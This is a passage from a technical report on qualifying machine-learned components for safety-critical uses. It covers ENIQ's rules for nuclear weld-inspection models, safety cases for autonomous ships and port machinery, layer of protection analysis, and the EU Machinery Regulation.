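False calls are a useful warning, but they cannot be the only one. In the experiments of Koskinen and colleagues, the network that missed most of the notches made no false calls. It had learned the background well but did not detect that type of flaw. False calls are therefore more likely to reveal a change in the weld or the equipment than a new kind of crack, which is arguably more dangerous.

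### How much a trial can prove

The earlier calculation for tests without a failure also applies to blind trials. A model with a 90% chance of finding each flaw has less than a 5% chance of finding all 29 flaws in a trial (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so a perfect score on 29 flaws supports a detection probability of at least 90% with 95% confidence. If the model misses one flaw, it needs to find 45 out of 46 to support the same claim.

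A trial of this size is expensive but possible. By the same arithmetic, showing that a model meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands takes about 2,995 demands without a failure. Testing alone is therefore a plausible way to qualify a model that looks for cracks, but it is much less practical for one that shuts down a reactor.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent and represent the flaws or demands the system will meet in use. The 2019 comparison shows how much these assumptions matter. If the 86 crack images had been independent, finding all of them would have supported a detection probability of about 96.6%. But the images came from only three cracks, and finding three out of three independent flaws supports only about 37% (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The different backgrounds and echo strengths add some information, so neither figure is quite right. But for judging whether the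 network would find a new crack, the real sample size is much closer to three than to 86. Even 37% is too high, because the network had trained on the same three cracks.

The qualification body has to use expert knowledge of the material and how it cracks to judge whether the test flaws are representative, because no formula can establish this. An echo copied from a real crack is realistic for that crack but gives little information about how other cracks vary. Trials of human inspectors have the same problem, but an inspector who meets an unusual echo may look for an explanation, while a model may have learned nothing that applies to it.

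### Models that keep learning

Recommended Practice 13 does not cover models that continue to learn after qualification. ENIQ outlines one way to use new data, in which a frozen model carries out the inspections while a second copy learns from the data they produce. Nobody may use the second copy's results until it has passed qualification as the next version.

This keeps the evidence valid, but a frozen model cannot learn about a new type of flaw until someone retrains and requalifies it. Repeated qualification also makes a lucky pass more likely. If a developer submits ten versions, each with a true detection probability of only 90%, and each faces a fresh trial with 29 flaws, the chance that at least one version gets a perfect score is about 38%, compared with under 5% for a single version. If the trials reused the same flaws, the developer would learn something from each result about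 a test meant to be secret. A qualification body should therefore count failed attempts and replace its test data from time to time.

VTT has also worked on assuring AI more broadly through two projects. IVVES, from 2020, is about testing systems that keep evolving, and CLEAR is about justifying and verifying the behaviour of AI in industry. Neither has changed ENIQ's guidance for nuclear inspection, which still requires a frozen model.

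The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers more of the safety case than ENIQ does. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, training, verification and deployment. For each stage it provides a template argument in Goal Structuring Notation. ENIQ can skip much of the early work because the plant owner already specifies which flaws the inspection must find. AMLAS would be the better starting point for a system without a target that clear. ENIQ's main strength is its outside panel, which holds its own data and decides whether the model passes.

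### The position in 2026

ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) now lists Recommended Practice 13 among its supporting documents, but its main text has hardly changed to accommodate trained models. ENIQ still prefers open trials for procedures and separate tests for people. It also rules out qualifying a procedure unless its decision steps are described in full, a standard no deep network can meet in the ordinary sense. ENIQ's concern is that the result might otherwise depend too much on one expert's experience. That concern doesn't really apply to a frozen model, which gives the same answer whoever runs it, but qualification bodies have to work that out for themselves.

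The methodology also lets certificates for procedures and equipment remain valid indefinitely unless something changes. For a trained model, the change may be in the data, since a new probe could alter the echoes while the software stays the same. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives such changes more attention. Its *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes discussions with industry about two uses of AI, and calls for monitoring in operation and a way to decide which changes require new validation.

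One of the two uses was close to VTT's work. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C were considering models for analysing X-ray images of welds, one to find defects and another to identify which of them need action. A radiographer would review all the images with actionable defects but only a sample of the rest, so the system would work mostly like the filter in ENIQ's table. The target was again 90% detection with 95% confidence, and the models would be frozen. ONR found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, but stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position. The developers' training and test sets contained no images of normal welds. They would need to add some to measure the system's false alarm rate on sound welds, and they could not use ENIQ's early warning without that rate.

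Regulators are less confident about uses where errors have more serious consequences. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs RegLab, in which regulators, plant operators and developers work through a hypothetical case together. The first case was a model that monitors live plant data for anomalies. According to the agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that explaining a model's output is not enough when the safety stakes are high, and that plants still need independent layers of protection. They also wanted high-quality, representative data, and recommended working groups to develop guidance on verification and validation.

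Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that participants suggested checking a model's output against fixed rules or a physics model, and preventing the model from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. They still considered technical justification an unsolved challenge. Research commissioned by ONR similarly found in April 2026 that there was no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that many nuclear applications are possible if conventional technology works alongside the AI.

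## Building the safety argument for autonomous ships, work machines and road vehicles

A nuclear inspection model has a narrow task, and the qualification body can decide in advance which flaws it must find. A self-steering ship, container carrier or car has to cope with other traffic, bad weather and unpredictable people. Most of VTT's safety work on such machines concerns autonomy in general, whether or not the machine contains a learned component. When it does, that component is usually used for perception. In *Charting Regulatory Frameworks for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship Testing*, a report for Finland's transport ministry, Ringbom, Viljanen and colleagues (2020) treated machine-learning models as central to automating a ship's lookout.

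### A safety case for a prototype ship

Designers of ordinary ships can mostly follow rules based on past experience. There was no such experience with autonomous ships, so developers seeking permission for sea trials needed another way to show that their ships were safe. *Safety qualification of an autonomous ship prototype for sea trials* (Heikkilä and Tuominen, 2016) proposed a qualification process that uses Goal Structuring Notation to link safety goals to evidence.

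In his 2016 master's thesis, *Safety qualification process for autonomous ship concept demonstration*, Heikkilä developed a safety qualification process for a demonstration vessel. Engineers break safe operation down into goals, plan how to collect evidence for each goal, and add the evidence as it becomes available. They repeat the process after any major change to the technology.

In *Safety Qualification Process for an Autonomous Ship Prototype* (2017), Heikkilä, Tuominen and colleagues applied the method to the prototype's situational awareness system, the sensors and software that work out what is around the ship. The table shows an invented safety case for such a system.

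| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The ship detects every vessel and obstacle early enough to avoid it |
| Context | Daylight trials in a reserved sea area, with a crew aboard |
| Strategy | Argue separately about detection, poor visibility and takeover by the crew |
| Goal 1 | The sensors detect any boat over 5 metres long at a distance of 1 km |
| Evidence for goal 1 | Report on trials with boats approaching from all directions |
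| Goal 2 | The system warns the crew when fog or rain shortens its range |
| Evidence for goal 2 | Comparison of the warnings with measured visibility |
| Goal 3 | The crew takes control within 10 seconds of a warning |
| Evidence for goal 3 | Timed drills in which an instructor switches off sensors without notice |

A reviewer can see that the top goal covers kayaks but none of the goals below it do. The developer would have to add a goal for small craft or keep such craft out of the trial area. The third goal also limits the argument to trials with a crew, so the safety case would no longer hold if the developer removed the crew, even if the software stayed the same. If a trained model recognises boats in camera images, the first goal needs further evidence that the trial boats resemble those the ship will meet.

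Heikkilä's case study covered only the early stages of the process. It produced a model of the goals, which the developers could use to collect evidence as the technology advanced. The study shows that engineers can break safe operation down into goals, but not that they can obtain the evidence or that the prototype was safe.

Two years later, Heikkilä and researchers from four universities assessed the approach in *Challenges, solution proposals and research directions in safety and risk assessment* (Montewka, Wróbel and colleagues, 2018). They found that its main advantage was communication, because people outside the design team could easily see which evidence supported which goal. They thought this might speed up approval, but wanted more case studies. The method has no tools for ranking goals by importance or estimating how likely the ship is to meet them.

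VTT has since developed a ship autopilot called Apilot. According to VTT's *Horizon looks bright for autonomous ships*, systems are tested in simulators before moving to special test areas at sea, where engineers can combine physical trials with simulated situations. VTT runs set scenarios and judges the results against acceptance criteria, which can provide evidence for the authorities. Simulation is a good way to test manoeuvres too dangerous to stage at sea, but it provides weaker evidence about perception, because simulated fog may not affect a camera the way real fog does.

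### Risk figures without an accident record

Formal Safety Assessment, the International Maritime Organization's method for assessing risk, usually multiplies the probability of an accident by its consequences. Suppose minor accidents happen ten times a year and cost €10,000 each, while a major collision happens once in 1,000 years and costs €100 million. Both have a risk of €100,000 a year.

Montewka and colleagues argued that treating such risks as equal hides important differences. The estimate for minor accidents may be based on hundreds of records, while the estimate for the collision could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. People tend to regard one catastrophe as worse than many small losses. The two risks may also need different measures, such as preventing the minor accidents but limiting the damage from a collision.

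The uncertainty is especially large for autonomous ships. They have no accident database, and Montewka and colleagues considered existing data on collisions and groundings hardly relevant to them. Software makes the ships harder to analyse, and accidents may have new causes that checklists of known hazards leave out. Even 29 independent voyages without a collision would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision is below about 10% per voyage, by the same arithmetic as for inspection trials.

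Montewka and colleagues wanted analysts to report how much they know along with the risk figure. When knowledge is weak, they could compare a design with a baseline instead of relying on absolute numbers. The offshore oil and gas industry had already moved towards describing risk in terms of uncertainty. Reporting uncertainty is more honest than giving a precise number based on guesses, but it gives an authority no clear threshold for approving a ship.

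STPA, which VTT also used on reactor feedwater controls, avoids the problem because it does not require estimates of probability. Analysts can use it before a design is complete. When they applied it to autonomous ships, they found a gap in emergency response, because rescue services currently coordinate with a ship's captain. Accident statistics from crewed ships would probably not show this gap.

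Montewka and colleagues also acknowledged several drawbacks:

- The results depend on the analysts' background, even when they consult outside experts.
- STPA gives no risk figure, which some people in the industry find hard to accept and which makes it harder for decision-makers to compare options.
- It takes a lot of time, and analysts have to decide how much detail is enough.
- Nobody can validate the results until autonomous ships are in service.

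The STPA results agreed with those of quantitative studies where the two could be compared. But this is weak confirmation because, as Montewka and colleagues noted, both may have drawn on similar literature and experts. They concluded that ship designers would still need quantitative methods.

An Aalto University dissertation, *Advancing safety in autonomous shipping through modern hazard analysis methods*, later combined STPA with Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probabilities of causes affect the probability of an accident. This can give decision-makers a numerical estimate, but for a new kind of ship, many of the input probabilities would probably come from expert judgement.

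### A container terminal with mixed traffic

Work machines have an advantage over ships because their owners often control the site. A large port can fence off an automated area and stop the machines when somebody enters. Small and medium-sized ports find full automation harder to justify, and may want automated machines to share routes with people.

VTT studied this arrangement in the AUTOPORT project, which ran from April 2019 to March 2021. *Safety engineering approaches and system analysis methods for autonomous mobile machinery* (Tiusanen, Malm and colleagues, 2021) described a container terminal where about half a dozen automated carriers would work among manually driven trucks, other machines and pedestrians. *Safety approaches for autonomous mobile machines in industrial environments* (2020), also from the project, concluded that existing safety methods for automated machinery did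 not cover machines that assess risks and make decisions during operation.

The standards offered two starting points. ISO 3691-4, for driverless forklifts, sets fixed requirements for particular safety functions and typically limits speed in restricted areas to 1.2 metres per second, which is too slow for many outdoor machines. ISO 17757, for mining and earth-moving machines, instead treats the site as one system that includes the machines, their supervisors, communications and access control. Engineers derive the safety requirements from the risks at that site.

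Tiusanen and colleagues thought the ISO 17757 approach could work for other machinery, but they wanted more guidance on how to divide decisions between a machine's on-board system and the central supervisory system. This division is important in a terminal because a carrier that loses contact with the supervisory system still has to avoid people.

*Safety risk sources of autonomous mobile machines* (Malm, Tiusanen and colleagues, 2022) presents a checklist of what could go wrong, based on standards, earlier research and VTT's risk assessments of port, mining and forest machines. Perception has one of the longest entries. A sensor may miss a person lying below its detection field, standing behind a container or wearing clothes the same colour as the background. A tilted vehicle may point its sensors too high or too low. The system may also fail to recognise fog and continue as if its sensors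 still had their full range.

Other hazards arise because there is no driver. If the brakes fail, a driver may be able to steer the machine to where it will do the least damage. A driver may also notice that a load has fallen off. Malm and colleagues found that sensors for outdoor machines often do not meet functional safety requirements without additional measures. The wider system must therefore also provide protection, such as access control and central traffic management.

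To organise the evidence, AUTOPORT extended VTT's data model for nuclear control systems to cover reliability, availability, maintainability and security. Software can search the records for requirements without a claim, arguments without evidence, and test results that nobody has used as evidence. Tiusanen and colleagues suggested that finding unused results might expose an attempt to hide bad ones. This check is valuable because a safety case can look complete when its developer has left out failed tests, but it can only find results that somebody recorded.

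### Layers of protection and shared failures

Tiusanen and colleagues also considered Layer of Protection Analysis, a method from the chemical industry for judging whether a system has enough barriers against an accident. Analysts take one accident scenario at a time and multiply how often the hazard arises by the chance that each barrier fails when needed:

*accident frequency = hazard frequency × failure probability of barrier 1 × failure probability of barrier 2 × …*

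For example, suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a carrier 0.1 times a year. One barrier slows the carrier near people and fails 1 time in 10. Another makes an emergency stop and fails 1 time in 100. The accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years.

This multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If both rely on a camera that is blind 1 time in 200, they will fail together at least that often. The accident frequency is then at least 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, five times the first estimate. If the barriers' other failures are independent, the total accident frequency is about 0.00055 a year.

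Better software for either barrier cannot bring the figure below 0.0005, and neither can a third barrier that uses the same camera. Adding an independent barrier that used radio tags and failed 1 time in 100 would reduce it to about 0.0000055, but only for people wearing a tag. Learned components can also fail together without sharing hardware. Two models with separate cameras might both miss a person lying down if neither was trained on such examples.

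Whether 0.0001 is low enough depends on the criterion. Tiusanen and colleagues described one under which a single technical system may add at most 5% to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. That rate is about 0.0002 a year, for people aged 5 to 15, so the limit is 0.00001 deaths per person a year. If the same worker were always the one at risk and every accident were fatal, the original estimate would be ten times the limit, and the shared camera would raise it to at least fifty times the limit.

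Another difficulty is that the formula suits hazards that arise about once a year or less, while vehicles in a terminal may meet at a crossing every hour or even every minute. Machinery engineers therefore usually work with the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. This makes sense for a brake that fails and stays broken, because in constant traffic an accident will soon follow, so the accident rate depends mainly on how often brakes fail.

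A learned detector can fail differently, by missing one person in an unusual position and then working normally again, so the number of misses grows with the number of encounters. If six carriers each met a pedestrian once an hour, day and night, a detector that missed 1 in 10,000 would miss about five people a year. Demonstrating even that miss rate would take the roughly 30,000 failure-free tests calculated earlier. The other barriers would have to prevent those misses from causing accidents, so the safety case would depend heavily on their independence.

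### Using UL 4600

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products, particularly self-driving cars. It requires a safety case but sets no performance levels, such as how many pedestrians a machine may fail to detect. Tiusanen and colleagues proposed applying the standard's structure of goals, arguments and evidence to work machines.

In their example, the goal is that the machine does not hit pedestrians. The argument is that it can detect and avoid them, including unusual ones and those who appear from behind obstacles. The evidence would be analyses, calculations, simulations and tests. But the argument is another claim, and it is difficult to support. A usable safety case would have to break it down further, for instance by type of obstacle, lighting and distance, until the developer could test each part.

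The AUTOPORT methods could be combined. STPA can find accident scenarios for layer of protection analysis, which needs them but does not generate them, and the data model can store the results for a UL 4600 safety case. Tiusanen and colleagues reviewed these methods but did not publish a completed safety case for the terminal, so it is unclear how well the combination would work in practice.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

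The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require an outside check of some machine-learned components in machinery from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as container carriers but generally excludes road vehicles and seagoing ships.

Article 6 of the EU machinery regulation requires special conformity assessment for the high-risk categories in Part A of Annex I. A third party must assess products in these categories, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. The categories include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. A manufacturer therefore cannot approve its own self-evolving pedestrian detector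 if the detector performs a safety function.

The law's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a model that keeps learning in service, but it is less clear whether it covers a frozen model. A narrow reading would let manufacturers avoid the third-party check by freezing their models, even though a frozen detector can have the same gaps in its training data as one that keeps learning.

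Later retraining raises a similar question. The law defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a new hazard or increases a risk and requires certain additional protective measures. If a machine's owner retrained a detector and made it worse at recognising people in snow, the risk would increase, but the change would seem to meet the definition only if it also required those measures.

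IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that an EU regulation of July 2026 removed machinery from the direct application of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for such AI exist, manufacturers can rely on the corresponding AI Act standards, where available. Third parties may therefore have to assess learned safety components for up to a year and a half before the Machinery Regulation's own AI requirements apply.

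VTT is leading AI4Machinery, a project that overlaps with this change. It runs from June 2025 to November 2027 and is developing AI for construction, forestry and mining machines. VTT is working on 3D machine vision, boom control and remote operation for an autonomous forestry machine and a rock-breaking boom, according to its *AI Powered Autonomous Control for Working Machinery*. The project aims to improve work safety and cybersecurity, but its public description includes no method for assuring the AI. VTT plans to combine autonomous operation with human supervision, and a safety case for that would need evidence that the supervisor notices errors in time.

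### From terminals to public roads

Road vehicles face many of the same perception problems with fewer outside protections. Malm and colleagues noted that work machines usually operate in restricted areas under central control, while cars travel individually, much faster, and rely on their on-board systems. They also noted that human error contributes to more than 90% of fatal accidents in the United States, so automation could save lives. This statistic cannot show that a particular automated car is safe, however, because the automation can make errors of its own.

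Evidence about perception is also not enough by itself. A test might show that a car's sensors can detect pedestrians at 30 metres in falling snow. Whether that is safe depends on how far the car travels before it stops:

*stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

If a car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared on dry asphalt or 2 on packed snow, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h on asphalt and 55 on snow. A sensor range that is just enough on the dry road would be far too short on the snowy one. A forklift moving at 1.2 metres per second would stop within about a metre even with the weaker braking, which is why low speed limits make perception much easier to assure.

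The developer could add a fixed rule that limits the car's speed to what its sensor range allows. With a range of 30 metres on packed snow, the limit would be 36 km/h. As with the feedwater limiter, engineers could verify this rule with model checking. However, the rule would need reliable measurements of the sensors' current range and the road's grip. If the system failed to recognise fog, it would set the limit too high.
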